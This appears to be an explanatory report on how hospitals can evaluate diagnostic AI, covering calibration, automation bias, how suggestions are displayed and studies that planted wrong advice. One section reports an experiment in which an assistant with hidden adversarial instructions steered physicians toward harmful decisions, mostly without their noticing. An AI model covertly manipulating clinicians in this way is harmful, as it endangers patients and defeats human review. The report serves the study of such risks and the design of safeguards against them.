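They also need a reliable final diagnosis. If they count everyone who had no scan as free of a clot, they will miss the patients whom a different hospital diagnosed a week later, so they should follow up patients for about three months. (Successful treatment can also make an accurate prediction look wrong, which matters most when the developers retrain the model.)

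Small groups give uncertain answers. The approximate margin of error is:

2 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

where *p* is the observed frequency and *n* the number of patients. With 100 patients and a frequency of 40%, the margin is about 10 percentage points either way. With 100 patients and 5%, it is about 4 points, which is nearly as large as the probability itself. The hospital would need about 1,000 patients to reduce that to 1.4 points.

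To find omissions, staff should take every patient whose final diagnosis was a clot and count how often the recommender left it out, then repeat this for a torn aorta, meningitis and other diseases that kill quickly. If the list included the clot for all 60 patients who had one, the true omission rate could still be as high as about 5% (3 divided by the number of patients).

### Recalibrating, using bands or withholding the number

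If the diagnoses are in the right order but their probabilities are wrong, the hospital can recalibrate by replacing each displayed probability with the frequency observed locally. In the invented table, 40% becomes 20%. Staff should fit the correction on one group of patients and check it on another.

The choice of recalibration method matters. In *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, the uncorrected probabilities from language models clustered near 0 and 1. Recalibration brought their Brier scores close to those of the best conventional models. But Platt scaling, which fits a single S-shaped curve, squeezed the probabilities into a narrow range. For two of the three diseases tested, this led to worse decisions than using the uncorrected probabilities, on a measure that weighs correct detections against false alarms. Isotonic calibration, which fits a series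 of rising steps, and the more flexible beta calibration did better.

No recalibration method can add information that the original confidence score lacks. If a model gives a confidence of 90 for almost every X-ray, recalibration can only replace each 90 with the same new number.

When local data are too few for exact figures, the screen can show a range such as "30% to 50%" or a named band. The hospital should define each band by its observed frequency and place the boundaries where the decision changes. With the invented harms above, the boundaries for a clot would be 1% and 9%. A single "low" band from 0% to 10% would hide the difference between a patient who needs no scan and one who needs it at once. (How clinicians react to numbers, ranges and words is a separate question about the display.)

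If a probability is uninformative or nobody has checked it locally, the hospital should hide the number but keep the diagnosis on the screen. Boie and colleagues also discuss having the model withhold its answer when its confidence is low, and point out that this would suppress correct answers as well as wrong ones. In a ranked list, withholding low-confidence answers could remove the clot listed at 5%, which is the diagnosis the doctor most needs to see.

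## Measuring whether clinicians catch wrong suggestions

Even after a hospital corrects the displayed probabilities, the recommender will sometimes rank the wrong disease first, and the patient then depends on the doctor to notice. The acceptance rate is the easiest figure to report because the software usually logs how often doctors accept its suggestions, but this rate doesn't distinguish a doctor who accepts good advice from one who accepts everything.

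### Acceptance rate and team accuracy

Suppose the invented hospital's recommender suggests the right diagnosis in 80 of 100 cases. Doctors accept 95% of its correct suggestions (76 cases) and 60% of its wrong ones (12 cases), so the acceptance rate is 88%. They find the right diagnosis in half of the 12 cases where they reject the suggestion, in a few of them by returning to a correct suggestion after more tests. The doctors and the software get 76 + 6 = 82 cases right.

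In general:

acceptance rate = *m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × *w*

team accuracy = *m* × *a* + *r* × (1 − acceptance rate)

*m* is the share of cases in which the model is right, *a* is the share of correct suggestions that doctors accept, *w* is the share of wrong suggestions that they accept, and *r* is the share of rejected suggestions after which they find the right answer. In the table, *a* is always 95% and *r* is always 50%.

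| Invented situation | Model right | Wrong suggestions accepted | Acceptance rate | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original habits | 80% | 60% | 88% | 82% |
| Doctors catch more errors | 80% | 20% | 80% | 86% |
| Manipulated model, original habits | 50% | 60% | 78% | 59% |
| Manipulated model, doctors catch more errors | 50% | 20% | 58% | 69% |

When the doctors catch more errors, acceptance falls by eight points and accuracy rises by four. A manager who saw only the acceptance rate might think the doctors had lost confidence in a good system. Manipulation lowers acceptance to nearly the same level, 78%, but team accuracy drops to 59%. If these doctors get 70% of cases right unaided, they would do better with the system switched off. With their original habits, the recommender helps them only if it is right in at least 65% of cases.

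Doctors with the same acceptance rate can also differ in skill. If doctors accepted 88% of suggestions regardless of whether they were correct, team accuracy would be 76%, lower than the model's accuracy alone.

The manipulated rows are based on the assumption that doctors' habits stay the same. But doctors might grow suspicious of a system that is wrong half the time, or an attacker might choose errors that are harder to spot than the model's ordinary ones.

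### Trials that planted wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image is. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly made by an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Number | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when it was wrong |
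|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group, which had only five members, lost more than a third of its accuracy. The figures come from different mammograms and include no unaided readings, so harder images could explain part of the drop.

Doctors who have been trained in AI can still be misled by its wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three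 of the six cases.

*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these errors. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The suggestion was amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which is usually fatal, and it cited a muscle test that was not in the case. A physician could have found the error by comparing the suggestion with the case notes.

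The physicians given flawed advice averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given accurate advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. These averages include the three unaltered cases. If the flawed advice affected only the altered cases, first-choice accuracy on those fell by about 29 points. Reading the wrong advice may have had an even larger effect, because only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

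Every physician took the course, so the trial cannot show how much it helped. No one worked without AI, so it is also unclear whether flawed advice was worse than none. A 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour, which Bihorac also describes, did measure how accurate clinicians were without AI. It tested 457 clinicians from 13 US states on cases of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model than when they worked alone. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had used recovered little of that loss.

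Doctors can also improve on bad advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues gave 228 US critical care physicians advice on difficult cases where the model was known to be weak. Those who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the model. One possible reason is that the physicians knew the field well and the mistakes came from a real model, rather than being written to be convincing.

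### An assistant that tries to mislead

*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, a preprint by Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues posted on medRxiv on 7 October 2026, describes an experiment with deliberately convincing errors. The participants were 225 physicians from 42 countries who worked in neurocritical care, the intensive care of brain injuries and similar conditions. They made a sequence of decisions about diagnosis and treatment on anonymised cases, with the help of a conversational assistant.

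Each physician used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions. The aligned version steered them towards correct options and the adversarial version towards harmful ones. A panel of experts had agreed on which options were correct and which were harmful. The physicians did not know that there were two versions.

| Result | Aligned assistant | Adversarial assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful choices, share of targeted decisions | 2% | 49% |
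| Correct choices, share of targeted decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful choice | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

The percentages come from 2,485 decisions. The adjusted difference in harmful choices was 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 43 to 51). Unlike in the mammography experiment, more experienced physicians had no clear advantage.

Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful choice with the adversarial assistant, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. The other 49 noticed something odd, though perhaps only after making a harmful choice. Only two physicians reported suspecting systematic steering. A hospital that relies on its doctors to report a manipulated assistant would therefore probably learn of it late.

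The aligned assistant's advice favoured the right answer, so the 2% figure doesn't show how often these physicians would make harmful choices alone. Part of the 47-point difference is the benefit of good advice, and separating that from the harm from bad advice would require a group working without any assistant.

The experiment also measured only what happens after somebody has changed the assistant's instructions, so it does not show how often that occurs. Yesil (2026), in *Adversarial AI easily manipulates expert physician decisions*, likewise notes that the cases were simulated and the steering was intentional. The effect might be smaller in the invented emergency department, because a ranked list cannot answer a doctor's doubts with new arguments as a conversational assistant can. The preprint has not been peer reviewed.

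### From simulated cases to real patients

A hospital shouldn't copy the 49% into its own risk calculation. In a clinic, a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis can still discover the mistake when the scan comes back clear, a nurse questions the drug or the patient gets worse. Most of these experiments stop at the decision, so they count errors that later care might have corrected. Participants also know that no patient will suffer, so they may check less carefully than usual.

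Other differences suggest that doctors in practice would miss more errors than participants in these studies. Errors affected half the cases for one group in the trial by Qazi and colleagues and about a quarter of the mammograms. A doctor whose software has been right 50 times in a row has less reason to check the next suggestion than one who has just seen it fail twice. Planted errors also often contradict information that the doctor can see, such as the drooping eyelids. But when the model is wrong because a fact is missing from the record, the doctor reading that record may not know the fact either.

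Doctors and models can also make the same mistake independently, as they did in the consultations that Cusacovich and colleagues simulated. Those cases were deliberately difficult, and easier ones would probably produce fewer shared mistakes.

Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, which do not establish how large or lasting the effects are. That seems right about the size of the effect, but its direction is better supported, since wrong advice lowered accuracy in tests that used images, written cases and conversation.

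### Correct advice that clinicians ignore

Doctors can also make the team less accurate by rejecting too many correct suggestions. Suppose the invented doctors accept none of the wrong suggestions but only 60% of the correct ones. Their scepticism would look like a strength, but team accuracy would be 74%, below the 80% they would reach by accepting every suggestion.

Algorithm aversion is reluctance to follow a computer's advice. It appears in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice and is strongest among experts, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary of a journal article. The physicians Wu and colleagues studied likewise left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. Busy prescribers who dismiss drug alerts by habit can also miss a real danger.

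With real patients, ignoring a good warning could lead to deaths. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial of 15,965 hospital patients treated by 39 physicians. Software analysed the patients' ECGs and, in one group, warned the physician when it predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the patients in that group had died, compared with 4.3% in the other. The software predicted risk rather than naming a disease, but its warnings could help only if the physicians acted on them.

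### The dispute over human review

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in JAMA in August 2026, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argued that a doctor's approval, which hospitals and regulators often treat as the final safeguard, can make care worse. They considered history taking, diagnosis, test selection, prescribing and the management of chronic disease, and predicted that by 2030 AI working alone would probably outperform doctors who use AI in some of this work. They made an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors.

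Their argument starts with a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which epocrates summarises. Combining people with a model improved the result when the people were better at the task and made it worse when the model was better. Their main medical example is the GPT-4 trial described earlier, in which the model alone far outscored the physicians who had access to it. They argue that if experts resist good advice and accept bad advice, adding an expert to a better model will introduce more errors than it removes. They also suggest that regular use of AI may erode the skills doctors need to supervise it.

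The invented example shows when this would happen:

reviewer's effect on accuracy = (1 − *m*)(1 − *w*)*r* − *m*(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)

The part before the minus sign is the share of cases in which the doctor rejects a wrong suggestion and finds the right answer. The part after it is the share in which the doctor rejects a correct suggestion and never returns to it. With the original habits, the results are:

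| Model right | Errors corrected, per 100 cases | Errors introduced, per 100 cases | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.0 | 1.3 | +8.8 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 2.0 | +2.0 |
| 95% | 1.0 | 2.4 | −1.4 |

Review by doctors lowers accuracy once the model is right in more than about 89% of cases. So Emanuel and colleagues could be right about a very accurate model even if doctors reject only one correct suggestion in 20. But the table also shows that doctors help most when the model has failed, which is the best reason to keep them. The table also counts all errors equally. With the 95% model, review is still worthwhile if the errors doctors correct are, on average, more than 2.4 times as harmful as the ones they introduce.

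The JAMA argument's reasoning is stronger than its evidence, nearly all of which comes from written cases and simulations. According to the systematic review, the GPT-4 trial involved 50 physicians and 244 completed cases. The physicians could consult the model as they worked, but the trial didn't ask them to check a diagnosis it had already made. A doctor who uses a chatbot badly can still be competent at checking its diagnoses. The trial also used an older model. A newer one might widen the gap, but doctors with more practice might also use it better.

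Two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care, according to epocrates. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online clinic that treats patients with AI. Vinod Khosla is a technology investor. These interests are a reason to check which studies they dismissed. For example, they dismissed a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT.

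In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Axios that physicians "have to be in the loop". He also objected that many of the studies were simulations, and pointed to research in *Nature* in which most patients could not communicate effectively with language models. Emanuel replied that ChatGPT was less than four years old and that his prediction was about the next four years. That is a fair answer about future models, but a hospital has to judge the model it has now.

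Robert Wachter, a physician whose book on medical AI prompted the article, accepts that people sometimes make a good result worse. Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, also expects AI to learn to extract the essential problem from a messy case. He disagrees about how much of a doctor's work that covers, because doctors do more than diagnose and choose treatments, and he expects patients to keep valuing the rest. His argument is about whether patients need doctors at all, and it isn't evidence that doctors are any better at catching errors.

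The Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, provides stronger evidence from real patients that doctors and software can work well together. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and the reading workload fell by 44%. However, the trial did not test AI alone, and Emanuel and colleagues exclude radiology.

In the adversarial experiment, doctors chose the harmful option in about half of the targeted decisions, so their review was a poor safeguard. But software acting alone on the same instructions could have carried out nearly all of those harmful choices. It makes sense for the invented hospital to keep requiring a doctor's approval, but not as a substitute for protecting the documents, testing the model and blocking dangerous drugs. It also makes sense to measure the doctors' two error rates, because the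 case for review depends on them.

### What clinicians report and what they do

A questionnaire cannot measure those error rates. A doctor may report always checking the AI's advice and still accept six wrong suggestions out of ten. Another may distrust the system but accept its suggestions because the waiting room is full. In the adversarial experiment, asking physicians whether they had noticed anything unusual would have failed to identify about three quarters of those whom the assistant misled.

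Fear of a lawsuit can also give doctors a reason to accept suggestions they doubt. US state medical boards advised in 2024 that physicians should be accountable for harm from their use of AI (Ashoo, 2026, *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*). Yet doctors who disagree with the software could be more likely to lose a malpractice case, according to research reported by Bettelheim (2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*).

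The randomised study *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* examined this pressure using a hypothetical cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. Each participant read one of four versions, in which the AI recommended a standard or an unusual dose and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. A court might judge a real case differently. Still, a hospital that wants honest overrides should tell its doctors in writing that a reasoned rejection will not count against them.

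Surveys help explain why doctors behave as they do. If many doctors accept wrong suggestions and report that they had no time to read the record, the hospital has a staffing problem that AI training will not solve.

### A test with planted errors

The hospital can measure both error rates on a copy of the recommender, using past patients whose diagnoses are known, because nobody should plant errors in live care. In a hypothetical test, 20 doctors each judge 40 cases, 10 without a suggestion, 24 with a correct one and 6 with a wrong one. Wrong suggestions make up 20% of those shown, which matches the recommender's real error rate. The doctors know that some suggestions may be wrong, as they should in ordinary work, but not how many.

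Staff show each case without a suggestion to some doctors, with a correct suggestion to others and with a wrong one to the rest. Otherwise, errors caused by harder cases could be mistaken for an effect of bad advice. The wrong suggestions should include mistakes the model has made, lists that omit a dangerous disease, and false rankings from the hospital's own simulated attacks. If doctors can normally examine the patient or call a colleague, the test should offer some equivalent, such as examination findings on request.

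| Measure | Number of responses | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy | 200 without a suggestion | 140 right (70%) |
| Wrong acceptance rate | 120 with a wrong suggestion | 72 accepted (60%) |
| Wrong rejection rate | 480 with a correct suggestion | 24 rejected (5%) |
| Right diagnosis after a rejection | 72 rejected suggestions | 36 right (50%) |
| Team accuracy | 600 with any suggestion | 492 right (82%) |

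The suggestions did not cause all 72 wrong acceptances. If doctors who saw no suggestion made the same wrong diagnosis in 25% of those cases, only 35 of the 60 percentage points come from seeing the suggestion. The hospital needs both figures because all the errors harm patients, but a better display can prevent only those that the suggestion causes.

The formula used earlier for observed frequencies gives a margin of error of about 9 percentage points for the wrong acceptance rate and 2 for the wrong rejection rate. The true margins are wider because responses from the same doctor tend to be similar. Staff should also weight the errors by harm, as in the tests with altered records.

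The hospital should report the results separately for junior and senior doctors, and for nurse practitioners if they use the system. With ten juniors and ten seniors, each group sees only 60 wrong suggestions, so a gap smaller than about 18 percentage points could be chance. The test would detect a gap of 26 points, like the one between the least and most experienced mammogram readers, but detecting a gap of 10 points would take many more doctors. Until the hospital has its own results, it shouldn't assume that a suggestion is safe because a senior doctor signed it.

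The test cannot grade individual doctors because six wrong suggestions are too few. A doctor who accepts 60% of wrong suggestions in the long run would accept two or fewer of the six about 18% of the time, and so look much more careful than they are.

The hospital should repeat the test with new cases after any major change to the model, and perhaps once a year even without one. Each repeat should measure the doctors' unaided accuracy again, because they may lose skill as they come to rely on the software. Sánchez cites a before-and-after study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before AI became routine and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over the same period could explain some of the fall. If the invented doctors' unaided accuracy dropped from 70% to 64% while team accuracy stayed at 82%, the recommender's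 apparent benefit would grow from 12 to 18 points even though the team made no more correct diagnoses. Staff should therefore compare each new result with the original baseline as well as the latest one.

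## Choosing how and when to show a suggestion

Once the invented hospital knows how often its doctors accept wrong suggestions and reject correct ones, it can try to change those rates by redesigning the screen. The recommender would still put the breathless woman's chance of pulmonary embolism at 40%, but the designers can show that estimate before or after the doctor makes a diagnosis, as one answer or in a list, with or without reasons, and as a pop-up or an unobtrusive line in the record. A choice that reduces one kind of error often increases another, and most choices take some of the doctor's time.

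### Before or after the doctor's own diagnosis

If the system shows its list of suggested diagnoses first and the list includes a clot, the doctor may look for signs of a clot and stop there. If the list appears only after the doctor has typed a diagnosis, the hospital gets an independent opinion, but the doctor may be reluctant to change that diagnosis.

The little evidence on timing suggests that late suggestions have less effect, whether helpful or harmful. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which suggestions improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming a first hypothesis, but hardly at all afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms and then reassessed them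 with AI output. They changed the rating in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%. Their confidence usually rose, which is harmful if the first reading was wrong. No group reassessed the mammograms without AI, so rereading alone might explain some of these changes.

A suggestion can also come too late to be useful. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, considered having software check each case when the clinician sent the patient to the pharmacy or laboratory. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that by then, many clinicians had explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda instead had the software check the case when the clinician finished typing in a field.

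The invented hospital could ask clinicians for a provisional diagnosis before showing them the list. If this takes 20 seconds for each of 200 patients a day, it adds up to about 67 minutes of the department's time. The rule that keeps pulmonary embolism on the screen for high-risk patients should apply even before the clinician enters a provisional diagnosis.

### One answer or several

The sepsis study mentioned earlier, published by Sivaraman and colleagues in October 2026, compared three ways of presenting the same model's advice. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians had to decide how much intravenous fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The model found the 100 most similar past cases and recommended the treatment with the lowest death rate among them.

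In the records of 6,928 patients, the model's recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the original doctors' decisions. That advantage disappeared in patients who had many abnormal results or whose plausible treatments were very different from each other. The experiment used complex cases like these because doctors are most likely to want help with them.

The 228 physicians who completed the study each decided four to six cases, choosing from 14 to 16 treatments. They saw advice in all but one case, which the software picked at random. One group saw a single recommended treatment, a second saw two or three options to consider, and a third saw one to three options to avoid. Five sepsis experts had scored every treatment beforehand, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the top score for that patient.

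| Advice shown | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% (106 of 225) | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No format differed significantly from having no advice, although the single recommendation came close (P = .077). The only clear difference was between the single recommendation and the options to avoid (P = .002). The study is therefore a reason to prefer giving a single recommendation to listing options to avoid, but it does not establish that either is better than giving physicians no advice.

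Physicians who saw a poor recommendation often followed it only in part, for example by giving the suggested fluid but changing the vasopressor. With poor advice, 38.8% chose a treatment one step away from the recommendation, compared with 25.5% of unaided physicians, though this difference could be due to chance (P = .09). Treatments one step away were optimal far more often than more distant ones. A list of treatments to avoid could put physicians off a good treatment. When the list was poor, the share choosing a treatment on it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

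Partial acceptance like this works only if the wrong advice is close to a good plan. The hypothetical doctor can order the scan and withhold the anticoagulant, but can't compromise between a diagnosis of pneumonia and one of a clot. The experts' scores are also only a proxy for patient survival, and most participants were academic specialists.

Participants' comments suggest why showing several options did not help. Six physicians, five of whom saw options to consider, described confusion or discomfort when the alternatives conflicted. Another 23 wanted the software to tell them what to do instead of what to avoid. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest showing the most direct advice first and letting the doctor open the alternatives.

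Showing only the leading diagnosis could hide a dangerous disease ranked second. The invented hospital could instead show the leading diagnosis with a separate line for dangerous conditions that the doctor has not yet ruled out, and show the rest of the list when the doctor clicks.

### When an explanation helps

Developers often argue that doctors can find a model's mistakes if they can read its reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues tested this with 101 US radiologists and 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, five diagnoses with brief justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

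| Format | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Model's first diagnosis correct | Wrong first diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 75% | 25% to 31% |
| Five diagnoses | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 65% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 80% | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify errors. Radiologists who saw this reasoning followed wrong answers much less often than those who saw the list of five diagnoses, but about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis with hardly any explanation. The comparison is rough because the model made its mistakes on different cases in each format.

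The group shown step-by-step reasoning also received better advice, because the model was right more often in that format. The researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the model was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Radiologists' accuracy was then 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the single diagnosis, and the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. This analysis excludes cases where the format changed whether the model was right, and a separate statistical adjustment for the correctness of the advice still favoured step-by-step reasoning. Even so, some of the 12.2 points probably came from the model's better answers rather than from radiologists reading its reasoning.

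The list of five may have done badly because it looked complete. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which people were less likely to think of missing possibilities when more possibilities were named.

Explanations can do more harm than good to readers who know less. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (2026), Teng, Tan and colleagues randomised 111 medical students who were new to diagnosis. Misleading explanations significantly lowered the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. The students' confidence was also a poor guide to whether their answers were right. These results may not apply to experienced doctors, but many hospitals rely on junior doctors at night.

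The problem predates language models. In the 2023 JAMA study led by Jabbour, highlighting the parts of the X-ray that a biased model had used did little to help clinicians. The highlighting shows which part of the lung the model used, but not why that part suggests pneumonia. It also won't show whether the model overweights the patient's age.

A doctor can check an explanation when it contains a claim that could be false and is quick to verify. For the invented patient, a useful explanation would include the hip operation five weeks ago with a link to the surgeon's letter, the heart rate of 112 with the time of measurement, and the fever as evidence against a clot. The doctor could then see if the letter described a different patient or the operation was five years ago. The non-existent muscle test in the earlier trial by Qazi and colleagues was also a checkable claim.

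A sentence such as "the overall presentation strongly suggests pulmonary embolism" only persuades, because it repeats the conclusion with more confidence and gives the doctor nothing to look up. A reference to a guideline is no better if the doctor needs ten minutes to find the relevant passage. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, notes that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify, and that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias.

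Even when every fact in an explanation is correct and well sourced, the conclusion can be wrong because the model has left out a fact that points to a different diagnosis. A language model can also give reasons that played no part in producing its answer, so checking them shows whether they support the diagnosis, but not how the model reached it. The screen should therefore show the strongest evidence against the leading diagnosis as well as the evidence for it.

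### Warning doctors about a doubtful suggestion

The screen can show the doctor how much to trust a suggestion instead of explaining it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians who had training in AI. In the trial, a nudge was a cue that encourages better judgement without limiting the doctor's choices. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

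The control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a rating with a traffic light. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's registration, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) would each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software would average the ratings. The light would be red for an average below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange for a higher one below 100%, and green for 100%.

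Suppose the usual accuracy is 85%. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 40% average 75%, so the light is red. If the third model gives 75% instead of 40%, the average is 87% and the light turns orange. Averaging protects against one overconfident model, but it can also hide a low rating from the only model that detected a mistake.

The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, an earlier trial by the same team, found that flawed advice lowered scores by 14 points. The nudge is promising, but the interval includes a very small benefit. The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial cannot show which one worked. Other models may also detect planted errors more easily than errors they would have made themselves, so the light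 could be green for a wrong diagnosis, which might be worse than no light.

The wording of the accuracy cue could matter too. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* split 175 students into three groups for a made-up diagnostic task. It told one group that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and another that it was right 80% of the time, and gave the third no information. It concludes that warning people about errors reduces the bias they pick up from the system. The students judged the colours of invented cells, so a hospital would need to test the wording on its own doctors.

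Asking doctors to consider whether they trust the software may not be enough, and unlike the traffic light, it gives them no new information. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, a Japanese study of 20 physicians, those asked to do this were right in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those asked were correct about whether to trust the software only 61.5% of the time.

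### Graded warnings at Penda Health

Penda Health has used graded warnings with real patients. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who treat patients without a doctor present after three years of academic training and a one-year internship. An early version of its software, AI Consult, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

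In January 2025, Penda introduced a version that uses GPT-4o to check the notes, tests, diagnosis and treatment in the background. A green mark means no concerns. A yellow mark means a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red warning appears as a pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing but can overrule.

Korom and colleagues compared 57 clinicians who had AI Consult with 49 who did not, over 11 weeks at 15 clinics. They report 39,849 visits in total, although their two groups add up to 39,579. Physicians who did not know which group a visit belonged to rated the records of a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main part of the study, from March, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult. Diagnostic errors occurred in about 35% of visits without the software and 29% with it.

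The raters judged written records, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be better documentation rather than better care. When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

Clinicians' responses changed over time. At first, the final check was still red in 35% to 40% of visits in both groups, although only one group could see the warnings. Penda then made the software faster, appointed experienced users to coach their colleagues, and told each clinician how often their visits ended with a red check and how they ranked among their peers. The share of visits that ended this way fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other. The share in which the first check was red also fell in the AI group, from 45% to 35%. Korom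 and colleagues see this as evidence that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. Clinicians may also have learned to write notes that the software wouldn't flag.

Other hospitals should be careful about ranking clinicians in this way, because it rewards them for making a warning disappear even when the warning is wrong. The physician raters found a diagnostic error in only 46% of the visits where the diagnosis was left in red. In the other 54%, the clinician may have been right to overrule the warning.

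OpenAI supplied the model, paid for the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI, and most of the others worked for Penda. The raters did not know what the study was testing, which limits how much these interests could have influenced the ratings.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of AI Consult, which followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers. None of its authors were from OpenAI, although three worked for Penda. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the result was also compatible with no benefit (odds ratio 0.77,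 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Independent experts rated the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate more often in the AI group. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* puts that result in its headline, but the ratings did not measure whether patients were healthier.

The trial also examined 1,000 red warnings. Experts judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them. Although clinicians had to look at these warnings, they followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinicians' response justified in only 28.4% of cases.

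Individual patients may still benefit. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer, Njeri, who heard an unusual sound in a baby's heart and said she would have missed it on any other day. She credited the software's check, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

### Deciding when to stay silent

A recommender can show its list in every case or only when it disagrees with the doctor. The second option requires the doctor to enter a diagnosis first. In the table's invented example, doctors working alone are right in 70 of 100 cases and the recommender is right in 80.

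| Invented situation | Cases | Does the suggestion appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 62 | No |
| Only the recommender right | 18 | Yes |
| Only the doctor right | 8 | Yes |
| Both wrong, with different diagnoses | 7 | Yes |
| Both wrong, with the same diagnosis | 5 | No |

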